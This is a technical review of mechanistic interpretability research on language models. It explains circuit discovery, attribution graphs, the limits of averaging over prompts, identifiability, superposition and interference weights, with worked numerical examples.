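The new method supplied the missing explanation for the prompt about Aunt Sally. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend to the title before a first name, here "Aunt", and add the information that Sally is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. "Sally" matches both, so these heads attend to it and copy it. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", but only in the input to the heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted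 common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

The method also revealed a mechanism that graphs with frozen attention could not have explained. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the important edges start from similar features on the word "banana", so these features don't explain the different answers. The difference is in which heads carry the information, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one at the query position made the first group attend to "banana" less and the second group attend to it more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to help the model check sums such as 18 + 5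 = 23.

Explaining a score doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because the softmax makes attention to each position depend on the scores at all the others. A head may attend to one word mainly because another word has a low score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every position, but they must search them by hand for the ones that matter. For the question about the Second World War, they found that heads attend to option B because of "correct answer" features on 1945. They could not fully trace how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from the question.

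## Whether a circuit describes one prompt, one task or every input

A circuit can describe a single prompt, a set of prompts that represents a task, or every input the model might receive. A circuit with a wider scope explains more but needs more evidence.

Attribution graphs have the narrowest scope. Lindsey and colleagues compare them to "execution traces", records of the steps a program took on one run. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39 and support the claim that certain features led to that answer, but it doesn't directly show how the model computes x + y in general.

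Most other methods describe a dataset. Edge attribution patching, for example, scores each edge on every prompt and then averages the scores:

average score of edge e = (1/n) Σ S(e, x_i, x′_i), summed over prompts i = 1 to n

Here S is the edge's score on prompt x_i and its corrupted version x′_i. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats this average as an estimate of the edge's importance across all the prompts the dataset represents. A circuit built from such averages supports a claim about the prompts as a group, but the model may not use the whole circuit on any given prompt.

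A circuit that held for every input would support a claim about the model's algorithm. It would have to specify which connections matter under which conditions, and it should predict the model's behavior on untested prompts.

### When a circuit combines two mechanisms

Suppose a model uses head A on half of a dataset's prompts and head B on the other half, while head C contributes a little on every prompt:

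| Head | Score on first half | Score on second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the researcher keeps heads with an average score above 0.3, the circuit contains A and B. It performs well on every prompt because it always includes the head that the prompt needs. But a diagram of the circuit would suggest that the two heads work together, even though no prompt uses both. The averages would also be 0.5 if each head supplied half of the answer on every prompt. The researcher could tell these two cases apart from the scores for individual prompts, but averaging discards them.

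Averaging can also hide a head altogether. A head that scores 1 on 5 per cent of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages only 0.05, which puts it below head C.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately created this situation by mixing equal numbers of prompts from two tasks. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must then name the object in one of the boxes. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the top 5 per cent of edges.

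| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28 per cent are in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, and its high faithfulness does not show this.

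Many of the edges were also dispensable. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43 per cent of the addition circuit's edges, yet it scores just as well on addition.

### Separating token positions

Many automated methods also sum an edge's scores across the token positions in a prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and looks unimportant. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, even though its largest effect is greater.

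They measured both errors on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Preventing scores from cancelling changed 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, while ranking different samples of the data in the same way changed only 3.9 per cent. The second error had about as large an effect as the first.

One method treats each component at each token position as a separate unit. It gives edges within a position the usual attribution score. For an edge between positions, it recomputes a head's output with one query, key or value vector replaced, then multiplies the change by the gradient. The resulting circuit can show which position a head reads from and where it writes the result.

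This is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema, which divides the prompts into labelled spans such as "subject" and "starting year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can write a schema automatically, and its schemas worked better when the researchers gave it information about which tokens most affected the model under study. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", it then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as a human-designed schema did. Without that information, it put all four digits in one span.

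Circuits that take position into account were as faithful as circuits that ignore it, with far fewer edges. Part of the reduction comes from no longer having to keep an edge at every position when it matters at only one.

In the example with heads A and B, this method would show whether the two heads work at different positions, but it would still put both in one circuit because it averages over prompts. It also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, which excludes some of the variation that might reveal a second mechanism.

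### Testing whether one task has one mechanism

Rai and colleagues also looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or replacing names with single letters. They found a circuit on 600 prompts of one variant and tested it on 200 prompts of another. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the second variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

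| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because the mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not work on sums of three. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. On that task, Qwen's circuit for recalling the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93, which fell to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

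To avoid combining mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose recording which edges have high scores on each prompt, grouping prompts with similar high-scoring edges, and then finding a circuit for each group. In the example with two heads, this should produce one circuit with head A and another with head B.

The method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For all seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, it also put the two variants into mostly separate groups, though the researchers had set the number of groups. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ.

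### Tracing one prompt at a time

Another way to look for several mechanisms is to find a circuit for each prompt and compare the results. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* with a method called ACC++. It explains why attention heads attend where they do, using a decomposition of each head's QK matrix Ω:

Ω = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

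attention score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_dᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_s), summed over k

Here x_d is the residual stream at the token the head attends from, and x_s is the residual stream at the token it attends to. For each pair of directions u_k and v_k, an earlier component can affect the head's attention by writing to x_d along u_k or to x_s along v_k. Franco and colleagues call what one component writes along one of these directions a signal.

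ACC++ traces a circuit backwards from the answer:

1. Find the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, rank the incoming signals by their estimated effect on its attention weight, after the softmax.
3. Remove the highest-ranked signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit.
4. Repeat this for the heads that sent those signals.

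The method needs one run of the model and no corrupted prompts. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its circuits have 154 edges on average. They don't show what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so some of their paths end at MLP layers.

The researchers traced circuits for sentences with 15 wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits fell into many smaller groups according to the wording.

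In GPT-2 small, both groups use name mover head 9.9, but the head receives different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, the signals have more general labels about parallel or repeated structure. They conclude that the head does the same job using two different mechanisms.

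The evidence is also consistent with a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues had already found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal about which position to avoid. Reversing the names reverses this signal, so the head's input could differ just because one variable changed value. The difference in labels suggests that the inputs differ in more than this variable, but one language model wrote the labels and another judged them. By that test, 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, and 31 per cent in the larger Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

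In the multilingual model mGPT, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences similarly grouped first by name order and then by language. Languages with more similar syntax had more similar circuits (r = 0.83), although the correlation is based on only six pairs of languages.

### When different circuits do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether such differences between circuits are evidence of different mechanisms. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should predict D. The researchers kept the task and layout fixed and changed only how common the words were in the training data. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using four frequency bands and a control set, with three fresh samples of each.

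Most of the difference between circuits from different word-frequency bands had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an overlap of 0.37, and two circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39. Overlap here is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the two circuits.

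The researchers then checked whether the edges found in only one condition did anything special for it. They added these edges to the core that all five conditions shared and compared the gains in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they were found in and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81 per cent. In every model above 70 million parameters, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

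The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last token from one prompt into another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94 per cent of the time, whether or not the two prompts were in the same band. They call the misleading differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

To check that their test could have found a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt indicating which to use. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to recall a memorised answer. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

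### Reconciling the three studies

The findings conflict less than they first appear to, because word frequency doesn't change what the model has to do, whereas Rai and colleagues changed the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object to recall. The two studies agree where their tasks are most alike: circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of sequence completion variants.

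Overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether their mechanisms differ. The pairs that failed to transfer in either direction had a median overlap of 0.45, higher than the 0.37 for the interchangeable circuits in Pythia. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and methods differ, but a researcher couldn't guess the result of the transfer test from either one.

Transfer tests can be misleading too. A circuit that works on two sets of prompts may contain a separate mechanism for each, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did. When the units are whole heads, transferring an edge to head 9.9 preserves the connection regardless of what information it carries, so the test could succeed even if the head receives different signals on the two sets, as Franco and colleagues report.

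The results also depend on how the circuit is tested. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the shared core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when the researchers kept all the outgoing connections of its components instead of only the selected edges. They also gave each edge a single score for all token positions, so they could have missed differences between positions.

Finding different circuits on two sets of prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for them. The evidence is stronger if neither circuit transfers to the other set, especially if circuits from repeated searches on the same set do transfer to each other.

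### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Some differences between circuits come from chance. Méloux and colleagues measured how much an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small. When they calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. When they approximated the effects with edge attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

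They then studied how this affects whole circuits, using three tasks and three models of up to about a billion parameters. They resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts at random with repeats allowed, and found a circuit on each sample. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their edges. Circuits found on newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts were more alike, with overlaps of 0.79 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that individual edges change with the sample while the general mechanism is more stable.

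The choice of settings can matter even more. On prompts about years, two versions of edge attribution patching found circuits of 28 and 10 edges in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model almost equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and report how much the circuits overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8.

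*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency band, but the circuits performed equally well on each other's test data. It therefore recommends finding at least three circuits and keeping the edges that most of them share.

### Several explanations for the same behaviour

More data would reduce sampling noise but might still leave more than one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the study of tiny logic networks, examined whether explanations are identifiable in this sense.

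One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers found 85 circuits, each of which could compute XOR perfectly on its own. They then tried to interpret every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average.

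They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with the two formulas above and looking for neurons that might represent their intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the formula always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total, so even this strict causal test did not show which algorithm the network was using.

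The problem grew with the size of the network. As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

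These networks are much simpler than language models, so the numbers may not apply to them. Pythia's many circuits also seem less troubling than the many explanations of XOR. The circuits differ in their edges, but their shared core contains the attention heads already known to copy repeated sequences, which suggests that they implement the same algorithm.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses several ways to respond:

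- Accept several explanations, provided they allow researchers to predict or control the model. The researcher should then state which of these the explanation is for.
- Require more of an explanation, for instance by making it account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm.
- Test an explanation against several criteria and trust it more if it passes them all.

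There may also be no reasonable set of criteria that leaves only one explanation. The researchers compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in different ways that give the same predictions.

### The case for local circuits

Circuits for single prompts avoid some of these problems. They aren't averaged over prompts, so they have no sampling error and can't combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Méloux and colleagues point out that a component's effect is well defined once the prompt and its corrupted version are fixed. Several circuits may still explain the same output equally well.

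Researchers can also find a local circuit without defining a task. If a model unexpectedly complies with a harmful request, they may not know which other requests would have the same result, or what those requests have in common. To build a dataset, they would have to guess. Lindsey and colleagues argue that mechanisms in language models are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need a way to look for them without a specific hypothesis. A graph of that one output can suggest what happened, and researchers can then design experiments to test it.

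ACC++ is a compromise between studying one prompt and averaging over many. Franco and colleagues group the circuits, then represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in that group. The representative is therefore a circuit the method found on a real prompt rather than an average.

### From many prompts to every input

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that future methods could merge graphs from many prompts automatically. Researchers already do something similar by hand when they look for what the computations on many related prompts have in common.

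The studies above suggest how merging might work. A researcher could group prompts with similar graphs, match their tokens using a schema, and keep the edges that recur in most of a group's graphs. Recording the conditions under which each edge appears would help avoid combining heads A and B again. They would also have to allow for feature splitting when comparing graphs.

Merging graphs can't recover a structure that their units don't represent. For example, there is evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Merging the graphs for thousands of sums might produce a more complete table without revealing the general method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a new kind of replacement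 model, trained to preserve relationships between inputs, might do better.

Even perfect agreement among many graphs would not show that a circuit is globally valid. If a model uses a second mechanism on 1 per cent of inputs, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.99¹⁰⁰). Datasets for circuit research usually come from a few templates rather than random samples of the model's inputs, so adding more prompts may not add any that use the second mechanism.

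For instance, a researcher might trace a thousand sentences like the one about Jack and Kelly, in which the correct name always comes second. Choosing the second name and choosing the name that occurs only once would both give the right answer on every sentence, but the two rules would disagree if the correct name came first. To show that a connection holds for every input, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of prompts, which they can look for in the model's weights, among other places.

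## How superposition affects heads, layers and weights

Superposition makes the connections in a network's weights hard to interpret, because many of them serve no useful function. It can also mix the computations of different heads and layers, so finding good features solves only part of the problem.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, shows the geometry. A layer with two dimensions has to represent three concepts. It gives each concept a direction of length 1, with an angle of 120 degrees between any two:

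w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read how active a concept is, the next layer takes the inner product of the activation vector and the concept's direction. The inner product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5. Reading one concept therefore also picks up the other two, which is called interference. A ReLU can remove it if only one concept is active:

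| Strengths of the three concepts | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are active, their readings are too low, and the weaker concept can disappear. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel out, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active concepts.

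The network can tolerate these errors if concepts are rarely active. Suppose each of the three concepts is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. If they share the layer's space, errors occur when two or more are active together, which happens on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If the layer instead represented two concepts perfectly and dropped the third, it would make an error on 100 inputs in 10,000. But if each concept were active on half of all inputs, both arrangements would fail on half of them, so sharing the space would not reduce errors.

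The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues also consider two concepts that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. A linear readout can explain at most half of the variance in either concept, however rare the concepts are. A readout with a ReLU explains 99 per cent of the variance if each concept is active on 1 per cent of inputs. A researcher who tests only linear readouts could therefore wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't represent a concept.

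Overlaps can be much smaller in a space with more dimensions. With 10 million directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least about 0.01. But one direction may overlap slightly with millions of others, so the network still relies on few of them being active at once.

Some overlap between feature directions is useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes networks that give similar directions to features that often occur together. For example, if "snow" and "skiing" had similar directions, the activity of one would strengthen the reading of the other, which is usually correct when both are present.

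### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several concepts even if their directions don't overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts by the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron responds to both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so the value read for one concept isn't affected by the other. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees would give each concept its own neuron.

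No rotation can do this for three concepts in two dimensions, because rotation doesn't change the angles between their directions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. Concepts are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single procedure can still recover each concept to a chosen accuracy.

This is harder to demonstrate in a real language model, where nobody knows the full set of concepts in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Wes Gurnee and others found neurons in the early layers of Pythia models that responded to both a particular compound word and unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons distinguished the compound word almost perfectly. Superposition would predict this, but Gurnee and others did not try to show that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons.

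### One computation in several heads or layers

A dictionary of features separates concepts that overlap in the activations. The attention heads that move those concepts between tokens can have functions that overlap in a similar way, and the dictionary doesn't separate these.

Suppose a layer has four attention heads and six kinds of information to move. Four heads form six pairs, so each kind can have its own pair, and each head helps move three kinds. When heads 1 and 2 attend to a token, both write the kind that belongs to their pair. Each also writes the two other kinds it helps move, so four other kinds are written once. A later unit with a threshold between 1 and 2 would keep only the kind that both heads wrote. Ablating head 1 would disrupt all three kinds it helps move, and studying that head alone would not explain how any of them is moved.

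The AI Alignment Forum post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained model with some of these properties. The model has one attention layer with two heads, and it must copy different information from a token depending on other tokens in the text. A single head can't do this because what it copies from a token depends only on that token. The model solved the task perfectly by using interference between heads that attended to different tokens.

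*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from ICML 2026, points out that a consistent pattern may appear only after the heads' outputs are added together in the residual stream. In language models, researchers don't know the underlying computations, so they have difficulty telling whether a confusing head has several functions or contributes part of a function shared with other heads.

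Even when the features are good, a connection between them can be spread across several attention heads. An edge in an attribution graph adds up the routes through all the heads, so its total can be right even if no single head explains the connection.

A computation can also span several layers. A cross-layer transcoder can shorten the resulting chain of steps, as it did with the Copenhagen features, but it leaves the attention heads as they are. The company Goodfire favours splitting up the weights themselves, partly because the resulting pieces can span more than one head or layer.

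### The dispute over computation in superposition

Storing concepts in a small space is easier than computing with them there. In *computation in superposition*, a layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a theoretical design that does this for yes-or-no inputs. Each neuron receives a random selection of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are on. To check whether inputs A and B are both on, a readout averages the neurons that receive both. Other inputs sometimes activate the same neurons, but the average is reliable when few inputs are on.

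It is less clear whether training produces such solutions. Much of the debate concerns a toy model with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each input is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. The network has to compute the ReLU of every input. One neuron can compute one ReLU, so a simple solution is to handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the other 50. This gives a mean squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network had a lower error, which seemed to show that it was computing in superposition.

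Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network had a residual connection that passed the inputs to the output through a random embedding. The embedding's directions overlapped slightly, so a little of each input leaked into the other outputs. Training this network is equivalent to training a plain layer on a different target:

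y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M contains corrections for the leaks. When Shi and colleagues set M to zero, the network did no better than the simple solution. A network already trained with M also returned to the simple solution's error as soon as training continued without M. Increasing M improved the network's performance up to a point. These results suggest that the network's advantage came from learning the corrections, though the researchers did not fully work out how. They add that the results come from single training runs without error bars.

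A second paper, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), kept the task but removed the residual connection, and therefore the leaks. The network still ignored half the inputs when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 functions about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error.

As a simplified example of why the loss matters, suppose the network can either compute half the functions perfectly and the rest with an error of 1, or compute all of them with an error of 0.75.

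| Solution | Mean squared error | Mean fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore half the functions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compute all of them roughly | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Squared error favours ignoring half the functions. Raising the error to the fourth power instead penalises large errors more heavily, which favours computing all the functions. Every other power above 2 that the researchers tried gave the same kind of solution as the fourth power.

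They also worked out how the network does it. Each input activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The output weights detect which set is active. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input for every pair they tested. They then rebuilt the network with its original sets and only three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in a set, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with about 28 times for the simple solution.

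The two papers' results are compatible. The original network probably did not compute in superposition, but a similar network trained with a different loss probably does. Neither result shows how common computation in superposition is in language models, which have many layers and a different training loss. If language models do compute this way, every neuron in a circuit for one function could also serve about ten other functions.

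### Virtual weights and interference weights

A *virtual weight* is a connection between two features that doesn't change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it as the inner product of what one feature writes to the residual stream and what a later feature reads from it:

V_st = (Σ d_s^ℓ) · e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from feature s up to the layer before feature t

Here d_s^ℓ is the direction that feature s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that feature t reads. An ordinary transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so its sum has a single term. If a cross-layer feature writes (0.5, 0.2) to one layer and (0.3, 0.4) to the next, and a later feature reads along (1, 0), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. When the earlier feature has an activation of 2, it adds 1.6 to the later feature's input, ignoring any rescaling by layer normalisation.

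This covers only the direct route through the residual stream. One feature can also affect another through attention heads, whose attention weights depend on the prompt, or through other features in between.

Even on the direct route, a large virtual weight may have no function. Suppose a layer writes three features along the directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ from the earlier example, and a later feature needs only the first. If the later feature reads along w₁, its virtual weights are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two, called *interference weights*, exist only because the three features share two dimensions.

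If the second feature is never active when the later feature matters, its weight of −0.5 has no effect on the network. But a researcher who sees only the weights would mistake it for inhibition. Even a perfect dictionary would not prevent this mistake, because the features would still have to pass through the same small space.

### A toy model with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied this problem in a network whose correct connections they knew. The task has 128 inputs and 128 outputs:

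y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The matrix A contains the real connections, and v is −0.1 for every output. The inputs and outputs form eight groups, each with 16 inputs and 16 outputs. About one in ten of the input-output pairs within each group is connected, and there are no connections between groups. This gives about 205 real connections out of 128 × 128 = 16,384 possible ones.

The network has to learn the task through a layer with only 16 dimensions:

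h = W_down x

y′ = ReLU(W_up h + b)

The small layer's virtual weights are the entries of U = W_up W_down. The layer can't reproduce A exactly, so U has many nonzero entries where A has zeros.

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between U and the ideal weights. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it on its own doesn't increase the loss. The two definitions can give different results, since a real weight may be larger or smaller than its ideal value.

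In this toy model, real weights and interference weights overlap in size, so a researcher can't separate them with a simple cutoff. In a simpler version of the model, two networks trained from different random starting values both had strongly positive real weights, but their interference weights were unrelated. Comparing training runs could therefore help identify the real weights, but retraining a large model would be very expensive.

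Testing each weight separately is also impractical at scale, because a dictionary with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion feature pairs. Olah and colleagues say their group developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid interference weights. These graphs include only features that are active on a given prompt.

They suspect that interference weights matter less than real ones for judging whether a model is aligned, but they are not fully convinced. Interference weights still affect the network, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

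### Weighting by how features fire together

Ameisen and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of interference by checking which features are active together on real text. They multiply each virtual weight by a factor calculated from the features' activations. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) uses the average activation of the earlier feature, counting only tokens on which the later one is active:

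ERA = E[1(a_t > 0) · a_s] · V_st

E is the average over all tokens in the dataset, and a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features. The term 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average contribution of s to t along the direct route.

Weak activations often have unclear meanings, so *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the later feature is strongly active:

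TWERA = (E[a_t · a_s] / E[a_t]) · V_st

Suppose a feature has two incoming connections. The first has a virtual weight of 0.8, but the features it connects are almost never active together, so its factor is 0.001. The second has a virtual weight of 0.1, but its factor is 2, the average activation of the earlier feature weighted by the activation of the later one.

| Connection | Virtual weight | Factor | TWERA |
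|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely active together | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Often active together | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |

The raw weights make the first connection look eight times as strong, while TWERA makes the second look 250 times as strong.

Ameisen and colleagues applied TWERA to a feature for saying the name of a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated features. TWERA moved most of these connections down the ranking and kept understandable ones, such as the connection to an "Ultimate frisbee" feature, near the top. Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features active in a narrow domain, as the same researchers did for addition.

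TWERA's disadvantage is that its ranking depends on the data. If the dataset contained no text about frisbee, the connection to "Ultimate frisbee" would score zero. If two features are active together because both respond to the same topic, a tiny weight between them can also score highly, even if it is interference. Ameisen and colleagues found high scores for many extremely small virtual weights, so TWERA does more than remove large interference weights.

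TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always turns another off, the two are never active together, so E[a_t · a_s] and the score are both zero, however negative the virtual weight is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features, but the score for these connections could be near zero.

### Interference in a trained language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder, and calculated all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs.

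In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse. Transcoder quality doesn't affect this example, because the weight connects two tokens directly.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a weight. Its *helpfulness* is how much the loss rises, on average, when they remove the weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to output token j, they estimate this as

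effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p_j is the probability that the model gives to token j. If s is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105. A large weight can thus have little effect if other parts of the network make its token very unlikely, as with "utions".

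Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes. Sometimes the largest weights were the helpful ones, as in a feature for Chinese text whose strongest connections promoted parts of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide than size to which weights were helpful. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Turner and colleagues calculate how a feature's activation would change without a given weight leading to it, so their measure can detect inhibition. The measure helped explain a feature that is active at line breaks in code. Spaces and line breaks receive similar signals from the surrounding code through attention, but strong negative weights from space tokens usually keep the feature inactive on spaces.

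Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights, far more than the original model's 2.9 million parameters. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that nearly half of all the virtual weights help the model on average. They also estimated that 2.4 per cent of the weights, still about 8 million for a tiny model, would account for 90 per cent of the benefit.

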